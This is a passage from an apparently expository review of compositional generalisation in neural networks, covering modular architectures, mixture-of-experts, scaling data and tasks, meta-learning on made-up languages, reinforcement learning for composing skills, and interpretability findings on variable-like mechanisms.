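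Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models to see how much this costs. In their simplest task, the input consists of two numbers and a label c that specifies which rule to apply:

y = α_c × x₁ + β_c × x₂

The researchers compared a monolithic network with three modular ones, each of which had one module per rule. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32. In the first modular network, a router received the whole input, and in the second, it received only the rule's label. The third was built to send every input to the correct module.

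Networks with correct routing performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. When the router received the whole input, the modular network usually outperformed the monolithic one, but often only slightly. Giving the router only the rule's label, which was all the information it needed, helped. Even then, it often failed to learn a one-to-one assignment, so some modules covered several rules while others went almost unused. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when correct routing was most valuable.

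These experiments are better evidence about specialisation than about recombination, because their out-of-distribution tests used larger numbers or different sequence lengths, not new combinations of rules. Mittal and colleagues used the same general settings for every model, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### What a module has to ignore

A module with a fixed job can still fail to specialise if its input contains too much information. Jarvis and colleagues analysed this in linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. In their artificial data, each object has attributes it shares with other objects, such as size and colour, and a marker unique to it. The network can use either to produce the right answer, but only the attributes help with new objects.

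Training makes the network pick up patterns in the data one after another. The strength a of each pattern grows with time t as

a(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δ × a₀)) × e^(−2λt/τ)]

Here a₀ is the pattern's small starting strength, λ measures how strongly it links inputs to outputs, δ measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the speed of learning. The strength climbs along an S-shaped curve from a₀ to λ/δ, and patterns with a larger λ rise sooner. But the pattern linking attributes to answers also contains the markers, so the network can't learn one without the other.

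For example, suppose that a simple linear model has to output +1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. It trains on two large and two small objects, with their other attributes balanced, and each object has its own marker. All the weights start at zero. All four objects strengthen the weight for size, but each marker's weight is strengthened by only one object. After training, size supplies 4/5 of each answer and the marker supplies 1/5. A new large object has a marker that the model never trained on, so the output is 0.8 instead of 1. If the markers are twice as strong, the output is 0.5.

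Jarvis and colleagues proved that undivided linear networks mix the two sources in this way for every dataset of the kind they studied. Separating only the output side of the network does not prevent this mixing. A module becomes systematic in their sense only if it receives the attributes without the markers and produces only the answers that depend on the attributes. This standard is strict, because a network that outputs 0.8 instead of 1 fails it even though it would still correctly classify the object as large.

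They found a similar effect in a non-linear image network that read three handwritten digits and gave its answer both digit by digit and as one of 1,000 numbers, from 0 to 999. When the two kinds of answer shared layers, learning the 1,000 numbers made the digit-by-digit answers generalise worse. With separate layers, the digit-by-digit answers had almost no error on new pictures. The designers knew which answers to separate, but in a photograph it is much less obvious which details are useful parts and which merely identify one object.

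### Recovering modules from data

Training can recover the right modules under some conditions. Schug and colleagues, whose theorem requires connected training tasks and a student network that is not too large, worked with hypernetworks. A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. In a simple version, the weights for a task are a mixture of modules:

W = z₁ × Θ₁ + z₂ × Θ₂ + …

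Each Θ is a full set of weights, and the numbers z specify how much of each module the task uses. The theorem shows that the student can recover the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation. For instance, it might learn Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂. Neither is one of the teacher's modules, but half their sum is Θ₁ and half their difference is Θ₂, so the student can still produce every mixture.

A module can therefore look unspecialised when examined alone, even if the whole set supports recombination perfectly. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that hypernetworks don't fit a strict definition of modularity, because their modules share information and are not independent. That may not matter for generalisation.

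In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that modular hypernetworks could learn to generalise to new combinations, while monolithic networks did not. Mittal and colleagues' results therefore don't mean that training can't find modules. However, Schug and colleagues' training tasks were modular by construction, and the hypernetworks had a matching form.

### Experts in language models

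Many large language models contain modules called experts, though mainly to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several small networks take the place of one large one. For each token h, a router scores all the experts, selects the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

y = g₁ × E₁(h) + g₂ × E₂(h)

Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses two of them for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion per token, so it can store more without a matching rise in computation.

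Despite their name, the experts in this design don't have to specialise in subjects such as law or biology. To prevent collapse, engineers often add a penalty when the router uses some experts much more than others. This spreads the work across all the experts but can make it harder to divide by subject. If 40% of the training text is computer code and each of eight experts has to handle an equal share of the text, at least four experts have to handle code.

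Evidence on how experts divide the work is mixed. Mistral AI found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that Mixtral selected, although the choice seemed to depend somewhat on syntax. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI found clearer specialisation by subject and vocabulary in its OLMoE model. In 2025 the institute made the division deliberate in FlexOlmo, where each expert trains separately on its own collection of text before engineers combine the experts. The main purpose was to let data owners add or withdraw an expert.

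Even a clear division by subject wouldn't show that a model can recombine what its experts have learned. To test this, researchers would need to train the model and a monolithic one on the same text, leaving out material that combines two subjects, such as chemical patents, and then compare the two models on questions that combine those subjects.

### Multiplying separately trained models

Modules can also be complete models. A generative model learns a probability distribution over pictures, p(x), and produces new pictures from it. Suppose that one model has learned what beaches look like, p(x | beach), and another has learned what night scenes look like, p(x | night). To produce a beach at night, engineers can combine them as

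p(x | beach, night) ∝ p(x | beach) × p(x | night) / p(x)

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula is exact if, for any given picture, whether it counts as a beach is independent of whether it counts as a night scene. Dividing by p(x) avoids counting each picture's overall probability twice.

Suppose that there are only four kinds of scene, all equally common in general, and that both models make some mistakes:

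| Scene | Beach model | Night model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach by day | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| Beach at night | 45% | 45% | 81% |
| Street by day | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Street at night | 5% | 45% | 9% |

For a beach at night, the product is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which is 81% of the four products' total of 0.25. Neither model needed pictures with both labels.

Both models did need to give beaches at night a reasonable probability, though. If all the beach pictures were taken in daylight, a model that fitted them perfectly would give a beach at night a probability of zero, and the product would then be zero whatever probability the other model gave it. Either the collections have to include pictures of beaches at night without the extra label, or each model has to generalise beyond its own data. Du and Kaelbling's product of models for independent variables avoids this problem because each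 model covers different variables and leaves the others free.

Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps. Engineers can combine two of them by adding the changes each would make at every step, since multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. For pictures that still contain noise, this sum only approximates multiplying the two generators' probabilities.

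### Recognising symbols and reasoning with them

Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network to turn an input into symbols, a step called symbol grounding, and then apply logical rules to those symbols. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested whether a system that learns symbol grounding also learns to reason with the symbols in new ways.

Shahid and Rothe used pictures of number puzzles such as Sudoku. Their full system keeps a table of how likely each digit is in each square. It repeatedly checks the table against written rules and adjusts the probabilities to satisfy the rules better. It can do this because it uses a version of logic in which statements can be partly true. For example, if one statement has a truth value of 0.9 and another 0.8, the claim that both hold has a value of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. During training, the system gets feedback on its table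 after every round. The comparison system, which they call "grounding-only", produces the whole solution in one step.

| Test | Grounding-only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Digits absent from training | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Harder puzzles that need longer deductions | 4% | 36% |

Both systems recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on, so poor recognition can't explain the gap on familiar digits. The result fits the paper's conclusion that grounding alone does not produce compositional reasoning. But the systems differ in more than their training objective. Only the full system works in repeated rounds, so some or all of its advantage could come from having more steps to solve a puzzle. The researchers also gave it the new arithmetic rules at test time, so it had to apply them but not discover them.

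Another version, which received the correct symbols and trained only on reasoning, solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system. Shahid and Rothe suggest that practising with uncertain symbols made the full system's reasoning more robust. If so, training the two parts together can help even when a designer knows how to separate them.

### When built-in modules helped

Built-in modules gave the largest gains when the division into modules matched the task and people supplied information that would otherwise have been hard to learn. Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the layout, and Ruis and Lake supplied the correct output of every module. A wrong division could be worse than none, as with the chain. Finer divisions weren't always better, and even a good division could reduce accuracy on familiar inputs.

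Modules also needed enough variety in their training data. They don't have to be trained in every combination, but a module trained with only one other can come to depend on it. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiment with learned word assignments, pairing each character with two others instead of one was usually enough.

The evidence is weaker for modules that have to learn their functions during training. Schug and colleagues showed that this can work when the tasks are connected and the network has a suitable form and size, but Mittal and colleagues found that ordinary training often fails to make good use of the modules. An engineer who knows the parts of a problem, such as the attributes of products in a warehouse, therefore has a good reason to build those parts into the network. Nobody has a complete list of the parts of open-ended conversation, so a designer who divides the model anyway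 has to hope that the modules will learn useful functions.

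## Can an ordinary network learn the structure from data?

If a monolithic network can learn to keep parts separate and recombine them, nobody has to list the parts in advance. Researchers have tried to achieve this with more varied data, larger networks and direct practice at recombination.

### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues gave plain networks a problem that seems made for modular ones. The data come from a hypernetwork of the kind that Schug and colleagues studied. Each task mixes up to K of its M modules Θ, each with a strength z between 0.5 and 1:

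y = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, and Ω is a final set of weights that all the tasks share. With M = 16 and K = 3, there are 560 ways to choose three modules, not counting differences in their strengths.

The student is a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so nothing in its design corresponds to a module. It receives x and a description of the task. The researchers train it on some of the tasks, with unlimited new inputs for each, and then test it on the held-out tasks.

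Generalisation improved when the researchers added modules, allowed more of them per task or held out a smaller share of the tasks. All three changes gave the student network more distinct tasks to train on. The number of training tasks it needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With enough data, networks with more layers or more neurons also generalised better, although larger networks can memorise more.

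The table gives the results for M = 16 and K = 3 with six ways of describing the task. The first two columns of numbers show how well a linear decoder, which computes weighted sums, recovers the module strengths from the description and from the activity of the student's third layer. All the numbers are R², so 1 is perfect.

| Description of the task | Decoding from the description | Decoding from the third layer | Score on new combinations |
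|---|---|---|---|
| List of module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The list after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The list scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The list with its ranges of values shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples of the task's inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the decoder could recover most of the module strengths from the third layer, but nothing useful from the examples themselves. The student had evidently learned to identify which modules were in use.

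Module strengths were easier to decode from networks that generalised better. When a student received the plain list but failed on new combinations, its deeper layers had lost information fully available at the input. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation in four image generators asked to draw things such as a red lion or three animals stacked on top of each other. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to decode from a late layer. An awkward prompt could make both decoding and generation worse, so this correlation doesn't show that orderly representations cause success.

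The near-perfect scores also depend on the task. In a second set of experiments, the student had to choose moves in a grid world whose rewards combined several preferences. It chose correctly in 92% of new cases with the simpler descriptions and in 82% to 84% with the scrambled ones.

### How a plain network can share modules

The student has to multiply module strengths by inputs, but its neurons can only add up numbers and apply ReLU. Redhardt and colleagues get around this with the identity

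a × b = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

which reduces multiplication to squaring. A network of ReLUs can approximate the square with a chain of straight segments. If n equal segments cover the numbers from 0 to 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so 50 segments keep it within 0.0001. The network can first mix the modules' weights in the right proportions, then multiply the result by the input.

They prove that, for a teacher of fixed size, this construction achieves an error of at most ε with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to

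1/√ε + M

Increasing the number of modules, M, from 16 to 32 doubles the second term, but raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960. A network that memorised each task separately would therefore need far more neurons as M grows.

The theorem proves only that the small solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues say nobody has yet shown when gradient descent is guaranteed to find it, but they suspect simplicity bias helps, because one shared rule is simpler than thousands of separate ones.

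### Rare and unconnected modules

Training on more tasks does not help if the tasks are poorly chosen. Generalisation suffered when the training tasks left out one module, or when the modules fell into two groups and no task combined modules from both. In the second case, the training tasks lack connected support. Redhardt and colleagues prove that two different teachers can then produce exactly the same training data, so no student of any design is guaranteed to match the right teacher.

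Rare modules caused a noticeable drop in performance even though the tasks were connected. Almost every rare module appeared in only one training combination, which a network can easily memorise without learning the module in a form it can reuse in other combinations. Making a few modules much more common than the rest did no harm. An uneven dataset can therefore work if even its rarest modules appear in several combinations.

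### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues studied what kind of extra data helps with pictures. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch to name two attributes of an object, such as its shape and colour. Each attribute has n values, and each value appears in k combinations during training, so the network sees n × k of the n² combinations. The researchers tried to give the networks the best chance of success, for example by using scores on the unseen combinations to choose the best version from each training run.

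With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the six combinations they had seen, but accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on the other three. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. On coloured digits, accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the 33% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that colour had become a misleading cue. If red digits in training are always a 1 or a 2, red counts as evidence against a 3, which is the correct answer for the red combination missing from training.

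Training on four times as many images, without adding combinations, still left drops of 60% to 80%. But this experiment was too hard to be informative because it used k = 1. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no learner can tell which of the two labels refers to the colour. More images also did not help in a fairer version that used k = 2 and photographs from MPI3D.

With the number of images held fixed, adding either more values or more combinations per value raised accuracy on unseen combinations. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 images, ResNet-50 got 66% of unseen combinations right when each value appeared in four combinations, and 95% when it appeared in eight. A vision transformer scored 71% and 94.5%, so architecture made little difference here. On a harder set of irregular shapes, the transformer did worse than ResNet-50, and doubling its training images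 did not help.

### Three phases of learning

To see what the networks had learned, Uselis and colleagues measured how close each network's representations were to a linear factorisation. They averaged the representations of all the images that shared a value, such as red, to get one vector u for that value. They then checked how well the sum of an image's vectors matched its actual representation f(x):

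R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u_colour + u_shape)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − average f‖²

They also trained a decoder on examples of every combination, including those the network had never seen, to find out whether the information was there at all. As the share of combinations in training grew, the networks went through three phases:

1. With under about 10% of combinations, the decoder named fewer than 80% of the values correctly, and the network itself was no better than guessing on new combinations.
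2. With roughly 25% to 75%, the decoder was perfect, but the network got only 60% to 80% of new combinations right.
3. With more than 75%, the representations were close to sums, with R² above 0.8, and the vectors for the two attributes were nearly at right angles. Accuracy on new combinations passed 90% in most datasets.

In the second phase, the network represents the colour and the shape, but its final layer produces the wrong output when they appear in new combinations. The networks trained on land birds and water birds had a similar problem, which retraining the final layer largely fixed. Here, retraining it would require examples of the missing combinations, which the engineer doesn't have.

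These percentages come from grids in which n stayed fixed while k grew, so they are not general thresholds. When the researchers added values and kept k the same, accuracy rose even though the share of combinations covered fell. Two combinations per value cover 67% of a three-by-three grid but 20% of a ten-by-ten one. The number of values and combinations seems to matter as well as the share covered.

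### CLIP and DINO

Large pretrained models might already have the right representations. Uselis and colleagues froze several of them and trained small classifiers on their outputs, again leaving some combinations out of the training data. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations of the irregular shapes, using the better of a linear and a non-linear classifier. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and both learn from unlabelled images.

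| Pretrained model | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 59% | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINOv2 (large transformer) | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP (large transformer) | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Overall, every pretrained model did better than a network trained from scratch, but all of them still needed many combinations. With the method from the two-combination theorem, CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. The irregular shapes look nothing like ordinary photographs, so some errors may come from unfamiliar objects rather than new combinations of familiar attributes.

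### Two meanings of scaling

These two papers seem to disagree about whether scaling leads to compositional generalisation because their experiments scaled different things. Redhardt and colleagues found that it can when they added distinct tasks, each with unlimited examples from the start. Uselis and colleagues found that it mostly does not when they added images of the same combinations, but they too found large gains when they added combinations instead.

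The papers differ in how much the network has to learn for itself. Redhardt and colleagues' student network always receives enough information to identify the modules, usually as a neat description, whereas an image network has to learn from pixels and labels which features belong to the colour and which to the shape. The claim about larger networks rests mainly on Redhardt and colleagues' artificial tasks, because Uselis and colleagues mostly varied the data rather than network size.

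### Missing combinations on the web

Web data contain huge numbers of examples but cover combinations unevenly. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, the dataset researchers used to retrain CLIP. Most possible pairs never appear, even though the words themselves are common. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. Other gaps, such as "electric cheese", matter less because few people need pictures of them.

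If representations were perfect sums, like the cushion prices, sparse data could be enough, because a small share of well-placed pairs would determine all the others. But the networks in these experiments needed much denser coverage. Web data also contain many words that appear in very few combinations, much like the rare modules that Redhardt and colleagues' student networks failed to learn.

Collecting more web data adds new combinations as well as repeating old ones. If a pair occurs once in every billion images, a random collection of 400 million has about a 33% chance of including it, and one of four billion has about a 98% chance. So on the web, unlike in the experiments, quantity and variety usually rise together. But most of the extra images repeat common pairs, so collecting more of them is an inefficient way to fill the gaps. Engineers could choose images for their variety instead,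 but they would need to know which parts matter, and Redhardt and colleagues point out that this is mostly unknown for real data.

### Practising on made-up languages

Another approach is to train a network on the skill of recombination itself. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. The network receives some study examples and a new instruction, all as one input, and has to produce the matching sequence of colours. These examples come from the language that they used to test both people and the network:

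| Instruction | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

"Fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" alternates two colours, and "kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it. The answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. In another episode, "dax" might be yellow or might stand for a rule, so remembering its old meaning doesn't help. To reduce its loss, the network has to learn to work out meanings from examples and combine them. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so it has to learn the new language while processing the examples.

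Twenty-five people studied 14 examples of the test language and then answered 10 new instructions. They got 80.7% right overall, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The best of ten training runs produced a network that got 82.4% right overall and 77.8% on the longer answers when its answers were sampled from its probabilities, and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer.

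The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into its training answers, at about the rate people made them. Even so, the network translated each word into exactly one colour in 56% of its errors, while people did so in 24% of theirs. Lake and Baroni's comparison with GPT-4 was preliminary. They concluded that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for that model, but this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

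The method also worked on SCAN commands containing "jump". An ordinary transformer got 99.3% of them wrong. After practising on episodes in which words of the same type exchanged meanings, the same kind of transformer got 0.2% wrong. To create these episodes, the researchers had to know which words were interchangeable. The trained network still failed on every command in SCAN's length split and every structural case in COGS.

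### Whether the episodes supply the bias

One objection is that the designers have only moved the structure from the network into its training data, since every episode follows compositional rules and the network learns to expect them. Lake and Baroni partly agree. They conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but does not by itself prepare a network for kinds of generalisation it has not practised. This fits the failures on longer commands and new sentence structures.

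Lake and Baroni reply that the systematic behaviour and the humanlike biases came from data, not from the architecture. People also need practice, since children get better at learning words as they grow up and spend years at school learning mathematics and logic. Lake and Baroni suggest only that practice may improve the same skill in children, not that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

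The reply counters the claim that training cannot make a standard network systematic, but it does not show that ordinary data provide the necessary practice. Ordinary text contains some similar practice, as when an article introduces a new term and then uses it in many different sentences. But such text is much less tidy than the episodes, and nobody designed it to make recombination the best strategy.

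### Composition through trial and error

Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. No one has to write out the steps for the model.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. According to *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a post that accompanied one of the main studies, sceptics point out that a model's advantage over the version from before this training shrinks when both get many attempts per problem. That would make sense if reinforcement learning only made the model more consistent at things it could already do.

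Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about composition. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model predict the result of applying several functions in turn to a string of letters. In an invented example, one function might reverse the string and another might double its last letter. The model first learned the separate functions and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The study's datasets include training problems that chain one or two functions and test problems that chain eight. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models can acquire genuinely new skills by composing old ones.

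In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems that used two skills separately, then tested it on problems that required both. Training greatly improved the separate skills. Accuracy on one kind of geometry problem, for example, rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were about 6 points or less. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined finding the greatest common divisor of two integers with finding the roots of a polynomial.

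### Chaining and combining

The two studies asked for different things. In a chain of string functions, the output of one step becomes the input of the next, and the problem states the order. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems for which applying one skill after the other would not be enough. One asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

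x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, but the paper's training example requires only real roots. The first polynomial has the real root 1 and the second has 2 and −2, so a model that only compared real roots would find nothing in common. To solve the problem, it has to use the fact that polynomials have common factors much as integers do, which goes beyond applying two known procedures in a new order.

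The training data also differed, since Yuan and colleagues included composed problems at level 2, whereas Sun and colleagues excluded every problem that needed both skills. OMEGA tests whether composition appears without training on combined problems, and for this model it mostly didn't. The results were better when the two skills were closely related. In the two most successful pairs, accuracy on the combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one of the skills with a neighbouring one reduced the gain substantially, and replacing both often removed the gain or lowered accuracy.

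### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly support the view that networks learn compositional structure by practising on composed problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. It trained models of four sizes on either ordinary problems or these joined pairs, then tested them on chains of three, averaging scores over eight attempts.

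| Model size (parameters) | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

All four models improved on chains longer than those in training, and the smaller ones improved most. Without training on the pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one, so size alone was not a reliable substitute for that training.

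*Select and Improve* (2026) found that practice at combining calculations may have to start before reinforcement learning. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the model had already trained on worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning substantially improved its performance on problems with three to five parts. If it had trained only on the separate calculations, reinforcement learning on the same problems brought no improvement. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

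The likely explanation is that training can only reinforce correct solutions if the model sometimes produces them. Suppose the model solves a composed problem with probability 0.001 and makes 16 attempts. All 16 fail with probability 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%, which leaves no correct solution to reinforce. If the model instead starts with a success probability of 0.1, at least one attempt succeeds about 81% of the time. Starting with chains of two could therefore work where starting with chains of three to five does not.

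*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments on chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning without a warm-up left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with the 11 that don't change the string's length. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%, using half as much training text as the runs without a warm-up.

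The sceptics' claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities is hard to test on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what such a model has already learned. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. Another method, in which the model trains on its own correct solutions, improved quickly at first but levelled off. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills, at least in a small artificial setting.

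Some new combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They treated each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes they hadn't seen. The models learned balanced trees, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4), before deep, lopsided ones. Trees that were deep on the right, such as 8 − (2 × (3 + 4)), remained difficult even compared with other trees of the same depth, possibly because the model has to write the first number before it has worked out the calculation that follows.

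Practice also seems to transfer mainly from composed tasks to the separate skills they require. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills could leave a model unable to combine them. The paper recommends that developers train on problems with several steps and checkable answers. For an assistant that uses software tools, this would mean practising whole workflows, in which one tool's output determines the next action, as well as individual commands.

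Developers can easily make such problems by joining existing ones, as in *Composition-RL*. But joining problems produces chains, and success on longer chains doesn't show that a model would detect the connection between integers and polynomials.

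## What is inside networks that recombine successfully?

A network that completes a new pattern correctly may have learned a rule that works for any word, or it may rely on associations that happen to give the same answer. To find out which, researchers examine its weights and its activations (the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input).

### Probes, pruning and patching

A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. If h is a list of activations, the probe computes w · h + b. Researchers adjust w and b until the result matches, say, the colour of the object in a picture. The decoders that recovered module strengths from Redhardt and colleagues' networks were linear probes.

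A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 older language models on how adjectives affect meaning. For example, a new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. One version of Meta's LLaMA-2 scored 78 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. Probes performed better than chance on all the models, so even the models that answered badly contained the information. Dhar and colleagues point out that their probes can't show whether a model uses it.

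Researchers use pruning to look for a smaller network inside a larger one. They freeze the trained weights and multiply each by 1 or 0. They choose the 1s and 0s through a second round of training, so that the remaining subnetwork does one task with as few weights as possible. They can then delete that subnetwork from the original network and see which abilities disappear.

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, those activations must influence it. This makes patching better evidence of what the network uses than a probe is.

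### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used pruning to look inside monolithic networks for components that each handle part of a task. In one task, a network received four pictures, each containing two shapes. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the picture that broke this rule. It could learn "inside" and "touching" separately or learn a single template for the whole rule.

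The researchers trained networks until they were almost perfect, then searched for a subnetwork that could judge "inside" but not "touching". If the network has separate parts, this subnetwork should do better on pictures that break the "inside" half of the rule than on those that break the "touching" half. Deleting it should mostly damage judgements about "inside". If the network uses a single template, the deletion should damage both kinds of judgement equally.

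Many networks, including language networks trained on grammatical agreement, showed the pattern expected of separate parts. But when the rule combined contact with the number of shapes, ResNet-50 had a compact subnetwork for contact and handled number more diffusely. In three cases, including that one, the pattern was not significantly different from what the same search found in networks with random weights. The vision transformer did not learn the tasks well enough to be included.

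Lepori and colleagues define compositionality in terms of a network's representations rather than its behaviour, and leave its connection to generalisation for future work. They describe a 2021 study in which subnetworks that solved one part of SCAN often failed on other parts. A network can therefore have separable subnetworks without reusing them where they would help.

### Variables in a language model

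Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Meta's Llama3-70B completes patterns such as

hat sky hat, dog cup dog, pen fox …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "pen". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "fox". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It got 95% right.

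They traced the process to three groups of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the third word as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads use the pattern of As and Bs to predict which comes next.
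3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that currently fills that role, such as "pen" for A.

The patching test for the first stage is clever. Consider two shortened prompts:

hat sky hat, pen fox …

sky hat hat, fox pen …

The correct answer to both prompts is "pen". The third word is also "hat" in both, but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If the activations at that word encode only the word itself, copying them from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If they encode its role, the model should now complete the first prompt as an ABB pattern and answer "fox". That answer can't simply have been copied from the second prompt, because it is wrong for both original prompts.

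The researchers measured the effect as

s = [z′(fox) − z′(pen)] − [z(fox) − z(pen)]

where z is the model's score for a word before patching and z′ its score afterwards. If "fox" starts 4 points behind "pen" and ends 3 points ahead, s is 7. The effects appeared in the expected layers and positions. Deleting the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while in a control test the researchers had to delete almost all the heads to do the same damage.

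This is strong evidence that the model uses roles, at least for this simple task. However, the activations in the first two stages retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the variables as approximate, and suggest this could explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) identified the whole circuit that a much smaller transformer uses to work out and apply compositional rules. They confirmed the circuit's role by deleting components, wrote it out as a kind of program, and used that description to change the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

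### When variables develop

Llama3's training data are too vast to tell what caused these mechanisms, so Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two patterns, then added it to the activations for new words. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the answer for the other pattern.

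One experiment varied the share of words that always had the same role in training. The flip rate was 98% when every word could be an A or a B, and close to zero when half the words were always As and the other half always Bs. Both kinds of network were almost perfect on ordinary test prompts. The networks trained with fixed roles could succeed by remembering which words were As, without comparing the words.

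More varied data made the mechanism more common. With two rules, the flip rate was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 words and nearly 100% for 500 or more. Training on ten rules raised it to 95% even with 100 words. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism if training continued long after they had learned the task.

A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer's design. This is good evidence against the claim that designers must build in variables. But the prompts were only five words long and always had the same layout, so the task was much easier for a plain network than ordinary text would be. The transformers reproduced only the first of Llama3's three stages. They applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating the activations until the correct word was in the position that the output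 layer reads.

### Modularity and accuracy

If orderly internals help networks recombine, a measure of order should predict which networks succeed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested this with their Compositional Modularity Index, which they took from their generalisation bound and estimated by patching. Across SCAN and COGS, the index correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on out-of-distribution test items.

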